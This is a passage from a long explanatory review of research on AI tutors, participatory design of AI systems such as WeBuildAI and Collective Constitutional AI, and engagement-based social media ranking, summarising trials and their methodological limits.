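Others convert effect sizes quite differently. Eedi, a British company that runs a maths platform for schools, translates an effect of 0.17 SD into two to three months of progress. Chung told The Hechinger Report that her own conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

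### What older tutoring programs achieved

Computer tutors that predate chatbots, such as Corbett and Anderson's Lisp tutor, are known as intelligent tutoring systems. Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review of 50 controlled evaluations of these systems found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations (SD). The average gain was 0.73 SD on locally written tests, which tended to match what the program taught, but only 0.13 SD on standardised tests. Reviews of human tutoring show a similar gap between the two kinds of test.

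Most of those evaluations compared a whole program with ordinary lessons, so they are mainly evidence that access to a good program helps. Adaptation may have contributed, but the programs' hints and immediate feedback may have too.

Chung and colleagues also list 31 earlier experiments on programs that adapt what students practise. Fourteen found a significant benefit, twelve found none, and five had mixed or partial results, such as a gain only for students who knew little at the start. The researchers used chatbots for part of their search, so they may have missed some experiments. They point out that several of the successful programs came with extra teacher training, or were compared with giving students problems in random order, which most teachers wouldn't do.

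A fairer comparison is with problems that get steadily harder, as in Taipei. Three of the 31 experiments made that comparison, and none found a significant difference in test scores. But the largest had only 212 students. An experiment needs roughly 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 SD, unless it adjusts for what the students knew beforehand. These three experiments would probably have missed a gain as large as the one in Taipei.

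The same calculation is a reason for some caution about the Taipei result. When the true effect is small, a trial with 770 students is more likely to reach statistical significance if chance has inflated the result, so the true gain may well be below 0.15 SD. Adapting the order of practice probably helps beginners a little, but there is not yet a second large trial to confirm it.

### Chatbots with and without guardrails

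There is more evidence on whether access to an AI tutor helps, but the results vary widely with the tutor's design.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two kinds of AI help with maths practice among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others had a guarded version, which used hints designed with teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer. A control group had neither.

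During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the guarded one scored 127% higher. Then they all took an exam without help. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the guarded one did about as well as the control group.

Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the trial is good evidence that an unguarded chatbot can harm learning, probably because students used it to get answers. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful, so studies that measure only practice performance can be misleading. The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but the students who had them learned no more than students without a chatbot.

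The trial doesn't show what personalisation adds, since both chatbots responded to whatever a student typed and neither planned the student's practice. More recent results are also mixed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle school pupils and another that lowered college students' grades.

### Hints, human tutors and AI tutors

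Human tutors are a harder standard to meet than a textbook. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model with further training for teaching. When a pupil got the first question of a maths unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint for that mistake or a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human.

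| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Performance on the next unit is the more useful measure, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated about a 94% chance that LearnLM was really better, which is encouraging but less certain than most researchers would want before concluding that it was. The evidence that LearnLM was better than written hints is much stronger.

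A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three quarters of the messages unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Their edits may still have affected the results. They most often edited to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described children who already had the answer and wanted to leave. The trial therefore supports using AI to help tutors, who could then look after several pupils at once, but it can't show how pupils would have done with LearnLM alone.

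The study also doesn't test long-term personalisation, because LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but nothing about her earlier sessions. It adapted to the mistake but hardly to the pupil, and still did at least as well as tutors who could remember her.

In a University of Cambridge experiment, Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan gave students aged 16 to 18 at one English college two 20-minute rounds of difficult maths problems. They randomly assigned each student a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints instead of answers. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that the students with human tutors solved the most problems. Afterwards, 5.8% of the students with human tutors reported feeling stressed,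 compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those who searched the web.

Students with the AI tutor reported working harder in the second round than students with a human tutor reported. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, asks whether human tutors are better at motivating and challenging students, or whether machines just offer a different kind of support. Ennion thinks the AI tutor helps students persist, while a human is better at noticing confusion and frustration.

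The experiment measured how well students performed while they had help. The Turkish results suggest that students who solve the most problems with a tutor's help may not be the ones who learn the most. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, and its analysis covered only about 150 students from a single college.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) announced separate research that also found AI tuition less effective than one-to-one human teaching, though fast and mostly accurate. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one of the AI tools struggled to give good feedback. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford University brief, likewise concludes that AI-led tutoring does not yet have the evidence behind it that human tutoring has.

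But many schools can't afford a human tutor for each student, so their real choice is often between an AI tutor and nothing much.

### Four weeks of science revision

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor, with the revision pupils would otherwise have done. Medly helps English pupils prepare for GCSEs, the national exams they take at about 16. It sets exam questions that need written answers, marks the answers by the exam board's criteria and adjusts the difficulty to the pupil. Each week for four weeks, half of the pupils spent half an hour on a Medly activity, and the other half spent the same time revising the same topic in any way they liked.

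Medly pupils scored an average of 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, against 11.39 for the others, an effect of 0.33 SD with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.48. This is larger than the gain in Taipei, but the two results aren't directly comparable because this trial tested Medly as a whole. Its pupils had structured tasks, immediate marking and software that adjusted to them, and the trial did not separate the effects of each. The test also consisted of exam questions like the ones Medly trains pupils to answer, which probably raised the effect.

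Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one, so 30.7% dropped out. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group lost 27.7%. If the control group had kept the same share of its pupils as the Medly group, about 26 more of them would have taken the last test. Those 26 would have needed to average about 45 marks to close the gap between the groups, but the test had only 35 marks, so the difference in drop-out rates can't explain the whole result.

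Pupils may also have left the two groups for different reasons. If mostly the weakest pupils left the Medly group, for example, while pupils of all abilities left the control group, Medly would look more effective than it was. Harrison and colleagues call their result preliminary, which seems right.

Four weeks is also very short, although it is not unusual. Of 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning that Chung and colleagues took from a recent review, only 13 lasted longer than eight weeks. A short trial can overstate the benefits of a tool that pupils enjoy because it is new, and it can miss benefits that take time. Eedi describes a two-year trial of its platform, analysed by outsiders, that found no clear effect after six months, 0.17 SD after twelve, 0.46 after eighteen and about 0.3 after twenty-four. Anyone who had stopped at six months would have concluded that the platform didn't work.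 These are the company's own descriptions of its results, though, and the jump at eighteen months and the fall afterwards suggest a fair amount of noise.

In longer trials, however, the software changes while the trial runs. Harrison and colleagues call this a moving intervention, and would rather run many short randomised trials and combine the results. Changing software is a problem for most of the evidence in this area. The Taipei chatbot ran on GPT-4o and the Turkish one on GPT-4, both far behind the models available in late 2026. Better models will make fewer mistakes and may give better explanations, but students may not use them more.

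### The five-percent problem

In a 2024 essay, "The 5 Percent Problem", the education writer Laurence Holt pointed out that companies often reported impressive gains from online maths programs for students who used them as much as recommended, but typically only about 5% of students did.

If 5% of a school's students gain 0.30 SD from a program and the rest barely use it, the average gain across the school is about 0.015 SD, too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The 0.30 SD may also overstate the program's effect, since students who practise every week without being pushed might have improved anyway. Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a pupil answered on Medly was associated with 0.18 more marks on the test. They warn against concluding that answering questions caused the higher marks, because keen pupils answer more questions.

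The best recent evidence comes from a study of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils were at least a grade behind in maths and had an extra maths lesson each day. The researchers randomly chose some of them to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in that lesson, while the others did their usual catch-up work, often on other websites.

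The Khan Academy group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part actively all year. Barshay (2026) explains in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that these gains are no larger than earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so this comparison relies on other pupils in other years, but it still gives little reason to think that Khanmigo added anything.

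The pupils had access to Khanmigo, and 96% tried it at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested question. Many pupils had tried to get the answer from Khanmigo, and largely stopped using it when it wouldn't give it to them.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that conversation will make tutoring personal. Guardrails prevented most of the harm in Turkey but drove pupils away in Tennessee. A chatbot that adapts to what a student says can't do much for a student who says nothing. The Taipei program had an advantage because it chose the next problem whether or not the student asked for help.

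Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to offer help automatically after a wrong answer, and founder Sal Khan told Barshay that he plans to give pupils credit for working through a mistake with it. Other researchers are adding human tutors. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes trials with 355 primary school pupils, some of whom used an AI reading tutor alone while others also had a human tutor to encourage them and sort out technical problems. Even with human support, getting pupils to use such software may be much harder than schools assume.

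*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports that emails advising students how to use a chatbot improved their exam results, but emails that only encouraged them to use it did not. Gallegos built the chatbot for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two experiments with about 300 students. Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students got emails encouraging them to try the chatbot. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, but their marks did not improve. Before the final exam, a random half got emails advising them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, generate practice questions and check the answers. Their scores rose by 0.21 SD, and their pass rate rose by 12 percentage points.

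Everyone in both experiments had the same software, so the difference was in how students used it. The size of the second effect is a little surprising, because the emails increased the share of students who used the chatbot like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain had come from those students, each would have improved by about two SD, which is hard to believe. The advice to practise and check answers probably helped other students too, or the estimate is too high. Either way, three emails are much cheaper than an adaptive algorithm, so a school could reasonably try them first.

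### Learning styles

A tutor could also adapt by asking students how they like to learn. According to the learning-styles hypothesis, people learn more from lessons that match their own style, which might be visual, listening or reading. The idea is popular with teachers and students, and it would be easy to build into a chatbot, which could ask once and then send diagrams to one student and text to another.

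In *Learning Styles*, Harold Pashler and colleagues (2008) described the experiment needed to show that matching lessons to students' learning styles works. Researchers would have to sort students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different kinds of lesson, and give them all the same test. The results would support the hypothesis only if the kind of lesson that produced the best scores differed between styles. The scores below are invented.

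| Students | Average after diagrams | Average after text |
|---|---|---|
| Say they are visual learners | 75 | 65 |
| Say they are verbal learners | 70 | 60 |

The visual learners and the verbal learners both did better with diagrams, so it makes sense to give everyone diagrams without asking about their learning styles. Someone who tested only the visual learners would wrongly think the hypothesis was confirmed.

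Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design for testing whether matching lessons to students' learning styles improves learning, and several of those contradicted the hypothesis. Such an effect could still exist, but schools have no good reason to spend money on this kind of matching. Students do have preferences, but these don't seem to predict which lesson will teach a student more.

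In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues also gave the chatbot one of three teaching manners at random. One encouraged students to discover things for themselves, another relied on repetition and feedback, and the third treated the student as a study partner. The manner made no measurable difference to exam scores. The researchers didn't match it to each student's preference, so this is not a test of learning styles, but the result suggests that the chatbot's manner mattered less than the problems students were given with it.

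The difference between beginners and experienced students in Taipei suggests that what a student already knows is a better basis for adapting than the student's preferences. Preferences may still be useful, because a student who likes the format may practise more, which is worth testing. A student who can't see a diagram needs something else. But if a diagram is the clearest way to explain an infusion pump, all the nursing students in a class should get it, even if only one tells her tutor that she is a visual learner.

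## Does taking part in the design improve the result?

A lecturer may know which step of a dosage calculation half the class gets wrong every year. That would help a tutor more than hearing a student call herself a visual learner, which gives little guidance on how to teach her. If knowledge like the lecturer's matters, a system should work better when people close to its use help to design it.

The obvious test is to compare a system that users helped design with one that outsiders designed for the same job. Researchers have rarely done this. Instead, they have mostly compared participatory systems with no system, or with whatever people were doing before.

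### Lecturers who built their own AI

The largest study is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). It ran for three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar applied subjects. Each of the 42 instructors wrote a plan for using AI in their own course. Building a homework helper from the assignment and the course materials counted as a plan, but letting students use ChatGPT for homework didn't. The researchers then grouped similar classes and randomly assigned each class to introduce its AI immediately or at least one term later.

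The instructors built 33 kinds of tool. In a sample of 30 classes that used them, 25 had a guide to the course material and deadlines, 19 had a coach that asked questions instead of giving answers, and 18 had a tutor for practice and revision. Eight classes had role-play, in which students might defend a recommendation to a demanding executive or turn a business problem into a mathematical model with help from a simulated factory owner.

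The researchers measured learning by scores in supervised, in-person exams. Since every course had its own exam, they compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes. Suppose the average mark rises from 70 to 74 in the classes with AI, and from 70 to 71 in the classes still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 3 marks. If the standard deviation (SD) of marks is 10, that is 0.3 SD.

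The actual estimate was 0.32 SD using individual students' scores, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The estimate using class averages, which include students who didn't consent to share their own data, was 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51). A gain of 0.32 SD would move a student from the 50th to the 63rd percentile. That is about twice the gain from adaptive ordering in Taipei, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be much smaller.

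Li and colleagues found no detectable change in engagement (−0.07 SD) or in students' ratings of their courses (−0.11 SD). They measured engagement by attendance, completed homework or activity on the course website, depending on the class. In a separate survey, students who said the AI had improved their experience outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by sixteen to one. But only 2,019 of 4,898 students answered, so the survey may have missed many who ignored the tools.

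Li and colleagues left ten classes, with 869 students, out of the exam analysis because students there could have used AI during the exam. The rule is sensible, since a high mark earned with AI help is weak evidence of learning, but it calls for some caution because it wasn't in the plan they registered beforehand. They also dropped two classes whose instructors barely introduced their AI, though another method that kept those two gave similar results. The exam analysis rests on 44 classes from the experiment, and the bottom of the estimated range is close to zero, so including or excluding a few classes could change whether the result is statistically significant.

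### Was it the instructor's design?

Li and colleagues think the tools worked because instructors know their own students. They contrast their result with earlier trials in which researchers or universities imposed one tool on everyone, and students did worse.

But none of the classes in the trial received a centrally designed tool. The waiting classes had no AI from their instructors, although their students could still use ordinary chatbots. The gain may have come from the instructors' knowledge, or any decent course tutor might have achieved the same. Many of the tools gave hints before answers or produced extra practice questions, and a central team could build those too. Comparing this trial with earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of instructors' involvement either, because teachers in the Turkish maths trial had helped to write the guarded chatbot's hints, and its users did no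 better in the exam than students without a chatbot.

The instructors could attend video meetings every two months and two workshops, borrow sample instructions for their chatbots, and use a platform that the researchers had developed with Google. The researchers offered the same support to the instructors who were waiting, so general training is unlikely to explain the gain. But the instructors were volunteers with a plan and technical support, and a lecturer whose university just tells her to build a chatbot might do much worse.

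The instructors also had an advantage that has little to do with understanding how students learn. Lecturers usually write their own exams, so they know what kind of practice will help students prepare. One student praised the AI for setting questions "close to the ones I could expect on the exam". Older tutoring programs also showed much better results on tests that matched their teaching than on standardised ones. An outsider couldn't easily have provided practice so close to the exam, so this is a benefit of local design, but it may not have improved students' grasp of statistics in general.

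A lecturer can also make her tool part of the course and, unlike an outside company, award bonus points for using it. Thirteen of the 25 instructors interviewed described uneven use, and one said that students ignored the AI unless it earned them bonus points or the class required it.

A trial with a third group, whose instructors all received the same central tool, would directly test whether taking part in the design improves the result. Giving some instructors a tool that a colleague had designed for the same course would be even more informative. If the tool worked as well for them as for the colleague, one good design could serve many classes. But if it worked only for the person who made it, the benefit would depend on how well the tool fits the class or how committed its designer is, and every instructor would have to design their own.

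The trial also provides little evidence about users as designers, because the designers were teachers. Students could comment on the tools, and some instructors revised them during the term, but the students had no vote. The results support letting people in the classroom make more of the decisions, but they don't show whether those people should include students.

### A university's own assistant

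The University of Maryland tried a more centralised approach in autumn 2025. It had built a study assistant that ran on GPT-4o and looked up answers in each course's materials. Researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their classes. The 30 instructors' classes had 2,379 students in total.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD when they compared sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

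Few students used the assistant, so this result may not contradict the 19-university one, though it appears to. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole drop in grades had come from these students, each would have lost about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. By the same calculation, the drop in participation would require a loss of 6 SD each.

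Access could also have affected students who never opened the assistant. Their instructors might have answered fewer questions, for example, because they expected the AI to do it. But this seems very unlikely to have had such large effects. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences between them, such as how strictly they mark, may be a better explanation. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low usage alone, and that seems right for the size of the harm. The low usage is itself a clear and discouraging result for the university.

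The Maryland assistant, too, was only partly designed centrally. Instructors chose which materials it could draw on, and could switch it from answering directly to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

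These instructors could customise the tool but mostly did not, whereas Li and colleagues' instructors had to write a plan before they could join. The plan may matter more than the freedom to customise, although the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university is still withholding the assistant from the rest of the campus.

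### Choosing the problems and handing out the notes

Liu also studied Goblins, a maths practice website available to about 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in the 2025–26 school year. Here, teachers picked the problems and could upload their own, while an AI tutor helped pupils through the steps by text, by voice or on a virtual whiteboard. According to Barshay, pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end maths test than similar pupils who solved fewer.

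Nobody assigned pupils to Goblins at random, so those who practised more may just have been keener on maths. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, which is impressive next to the 5% who typically use online maths programs as recommended. But two problems a week is a very low bar, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

Barshay suggests the teachers' control over the problems may have helped. Liu gives more credit to a talking cartoon of the pupil's own teacher. The study can't separate the two effects, and if Liu is right, the pupils may have responded more to a familiar face than to their teacher's decisions.

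Teachers' involvement doesn't always help. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. A randomly chosen group of teachers received a ready-made assistant, built on ChatGPT and fitted to the national curriculum, which they used mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than other students did. Average scores on outside exams didn't change overall, but scores fell in the classes of teachers whose students had done poorly before the trial.

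Alp Sungu, who led the trial and is one of Li's many co-authors, suspects that stronger teachers treated the AI's output as a first draft while weaker ones handed it out unchanged. The researchers didn't examine the material, so this explanation is untested. If he is right, giving teachers an open-ended tool doesn't make them designers, and the teachers who would gain most from good material may be the least likely to improve what the AI gives them. The volunteers in the 19-university trial were probably more like the stronger teachers.

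### Who should get the leftover food?

A lecturer can design a system for her own class, but many systems serve groups whose interests conflict. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often picking the most convenient one, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but would mean longer drives for the volunteers.

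In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let the people involved with a charity write the rule for an algorithm that recommends which organisations should receive its donations. The 23 participants were three of the charity's staff, six volunteers, eight people from recipient organisations and six from donor organisations. They met the researchers for several sessions over a year and were paid $10 an hour. Eight dropped out before the end.

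The researchers turned their views into a rule in four steps:

1. They drew up a list of factors from earlier interviews, including the length of the drive, the poverty rate near the recipient and the time since its last donation.
2. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and the researchers trained a small model to predict that person's choices. Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor.
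3. Each participant looked at examples of what the two models would decide, and picked the one that better matched their beliefs.
4. For every new donation, all the participants' models rank the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count.

In a Borda count with three options, an option earns two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place. The models in this example are invented.

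| Recipient | Volunteer's model | Pantry worker's model | Staff member's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, in a wealthy area | 1st (2) | 3rd (0) | 3rd (0) | 2 |
| Medium drive, some poverty | 2nd (1) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 4 |
| Long drive, high poverty | 3rd (0) | 1st (2) | 2nd (1) | 3 |

The middle option wins because nobody ranks it last. A dispatcher then sees the ranking, along with the average rank each group's models gave each recipient, and makes the final decision.

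When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making the trips less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions, a benefit the researchers hadn't set out to find.

This still doesn't directly test whether participation improved the result, because each dispatcher had more than a hundred donations to handle on a busy day, and any algorithm that took poverty into account might have been fairer than they were. The trust is easier to attribute to participation, though the people who felt it had spent months building the algorithm. All but one of the participants were white, and none were clients of the food pantries, so the people with the most at stake had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that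 pantry staff spoke for the clients because clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them.

*WeBuildAI*'s method also limits what participants can ask for. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper about algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences can hold back progress towards justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. In *WeBuildAI*, a pantry worker can ask for the food algorithm to give more weight to poverty, but she can't use the method to propose that the charity hire drivers, even though that might remove much of the conflict.

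### A thousand Americans write a chatbot's rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with a far larger group. Anthropic trains its chatbots partly with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to write a new one. The group was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

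Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and instructions they couldn't implement through training, the researchers had 275 statements left.

The researchers then chose which statements had enough support to keep. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose the larger group has two thirds of the participants. If everybody in it supports a statement but only 70% of the smaller group does, the statement has 90% support overall but scores 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off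 was about 0.72, so the researchers would have kept only the second statement. They chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But the scoring protects only groups that the software detects, and the software found two. A minority of 3% that votes differently on a single issue would be counted as part of one of those groups.

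Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. This comes closer to the direct test than any of the education studies, because the two models differed in who had written their rules. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths and were about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested. On contentious topics, it was more likely than the other model to recast the question positively instead of refusing.

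The public's rules therefore did not reduce the model's measured ability and may have made it fairer. There was only one model of each kind, so it is hard to know whether another thousand people would have produced the same improvement. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how well such models follow any particular principle. A participant could see her statement in the final list without knowing whether it had changed any of the model's answers.

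The company's researchers also made many of the choices. They wrote the first statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles, and decided what to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to merge similar ideas. They published the data and were open about these decisions. The process still counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though the follow-through was unusually good.

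### Students as designers

Studies in which students help to design an AI tutor are small and mostly report what the students thought of the experience. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), school pupils spent four weeks trying out an AI programming tutor while researchers refined its instructions in response. Each day the pupils reported whether they had finished the task, what they had understood and what had confused them. Each week they rated how well the tutorial matched their level, how clear its explanations were and whether it had adapted to their difficulties, and said whether the tutor had become more helpful since earlier in the week. Two researchers sorted the comments into themes, such as how clear the explanations were and how the pupils worked with the AI.

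Answers like these are good for finding faults. If a pupil writes that an example confused her, the designers can fix it that afternoon. Such answers are much weaker evidence that the tutor teaches better, because pupils get better at programming over four weeks anyway, and may want to be kind to researchers who have just changed something at their request. In another project, *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), pupils helped design AI classmates to work with on maths problems. It is hard to find trials that compare exam results from a tutor students helped design with results from one they didn't.

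The 19-university survey gives some idea of what students would ask for. Of the 1,157 students who made a useful criticism or suggestion, 23% wanted harder or more varied practice, 24% wanted to use the AI more regularly during the course, and 20% wanted it to match the course more closely. Only 9% wanted less AI. This suggests that students wouldn't just ask for easier work, but they answered at the end of the course, when asking for harder questions no longer meant more work for them.

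A proper test needn't be expensive. A university could build two versions of the same tutor, one with a group of students and one without, and randomly assign each student in the following year's class to one of them. The student designers should be left out of the comparison, since they will probably have learned a good deal about a topic such as infusion rates from spending a month working out how to explain it.

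## Does behaviour on a feed show what people want?

A university can ask students what they think of a tutor, but a feed ranks posts mostly by predicting what each viewer will do with them. That ranking serves viewers well only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they want. Researchers have tested this on social media, in online shops and at an employment service, with quite different results.

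### Twitter users rate their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for an audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each user, and hid them from the user during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

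She then went through all these tweets in random order. For each one, she said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made her feel, and whether she wanted to see tweets like it. If she considered a tweet political, she also said how far left or right it leaned and whether its author was hostile to the other side.

The newest tweets were the baseline because someone whose feed is full of anger may simply follow angry people. Whom they follow can't explain the anger that the ranking adds. The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the baseline in standard deviations (SD).

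| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking picked angrier and more hostile tweets, which left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier, since platforms tend to keep whichever version brings users back. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

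The last row is the most important for engagement ranking. Participants said they wanted the tweets it picked only very slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, however, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than without it.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The algorithm also partly influences the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. The results come from an older version of the feed. Twitter's formula in April 2023 predicted only ten kinds of engagement, far fewer than X's does now, so X's present feed could do better or worse.

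### Re-ranking by what people said

Milli and colleagues also built each participant a new feed based on her stated preferences. A tweet scored 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement ranking. They were also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and the new one was more pleasant partly because they heard less from those who disagreed with them.

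The researchers largely fixed this with a small change. When two tweets had the same score, they picked the one without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a platform can often favour civil posts without overruling anything its users have said.

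The experiment drew from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. A larger pool is feasible. The browser extension in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) fetches several batches of posts from a user's "For You" timeline on X, ranks them by a chosen value and displays the top twenty.

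### Twenty young adults edit a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants had engaged about equally with reliable and unreliable sources in the mock feed, but they gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

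Twenty of them went on to an interview, where each built a news feed for one of three imaginary people: an activist, a free thinker or a young conservative. They put 15 posts in order and threw out any they didn't want. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

The feeds people built were further from the engagement ranking than random feeds were. The researchers measured this with rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings and gives most weight to the top. In a simpler count, someone who picked five of the 15 posts at random would include 1.7 of the five most engaging ones on average, so a feed with only one of them is further from the engagement ranking than chance would predict. Ignoring popularity would have given a result close to chance, but participants put trustworthy sources first, and the most popular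 posts in this collection were more often memes and screenshots from less trustworthy ones.

This is weaker evidence against real feeds than it seems. The engagement ranking was the same for everybody, whereas X predicts what each viewer will do. A post's popularity across Facebook may be a poor guide to whether a particular person will engage with it. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary person.

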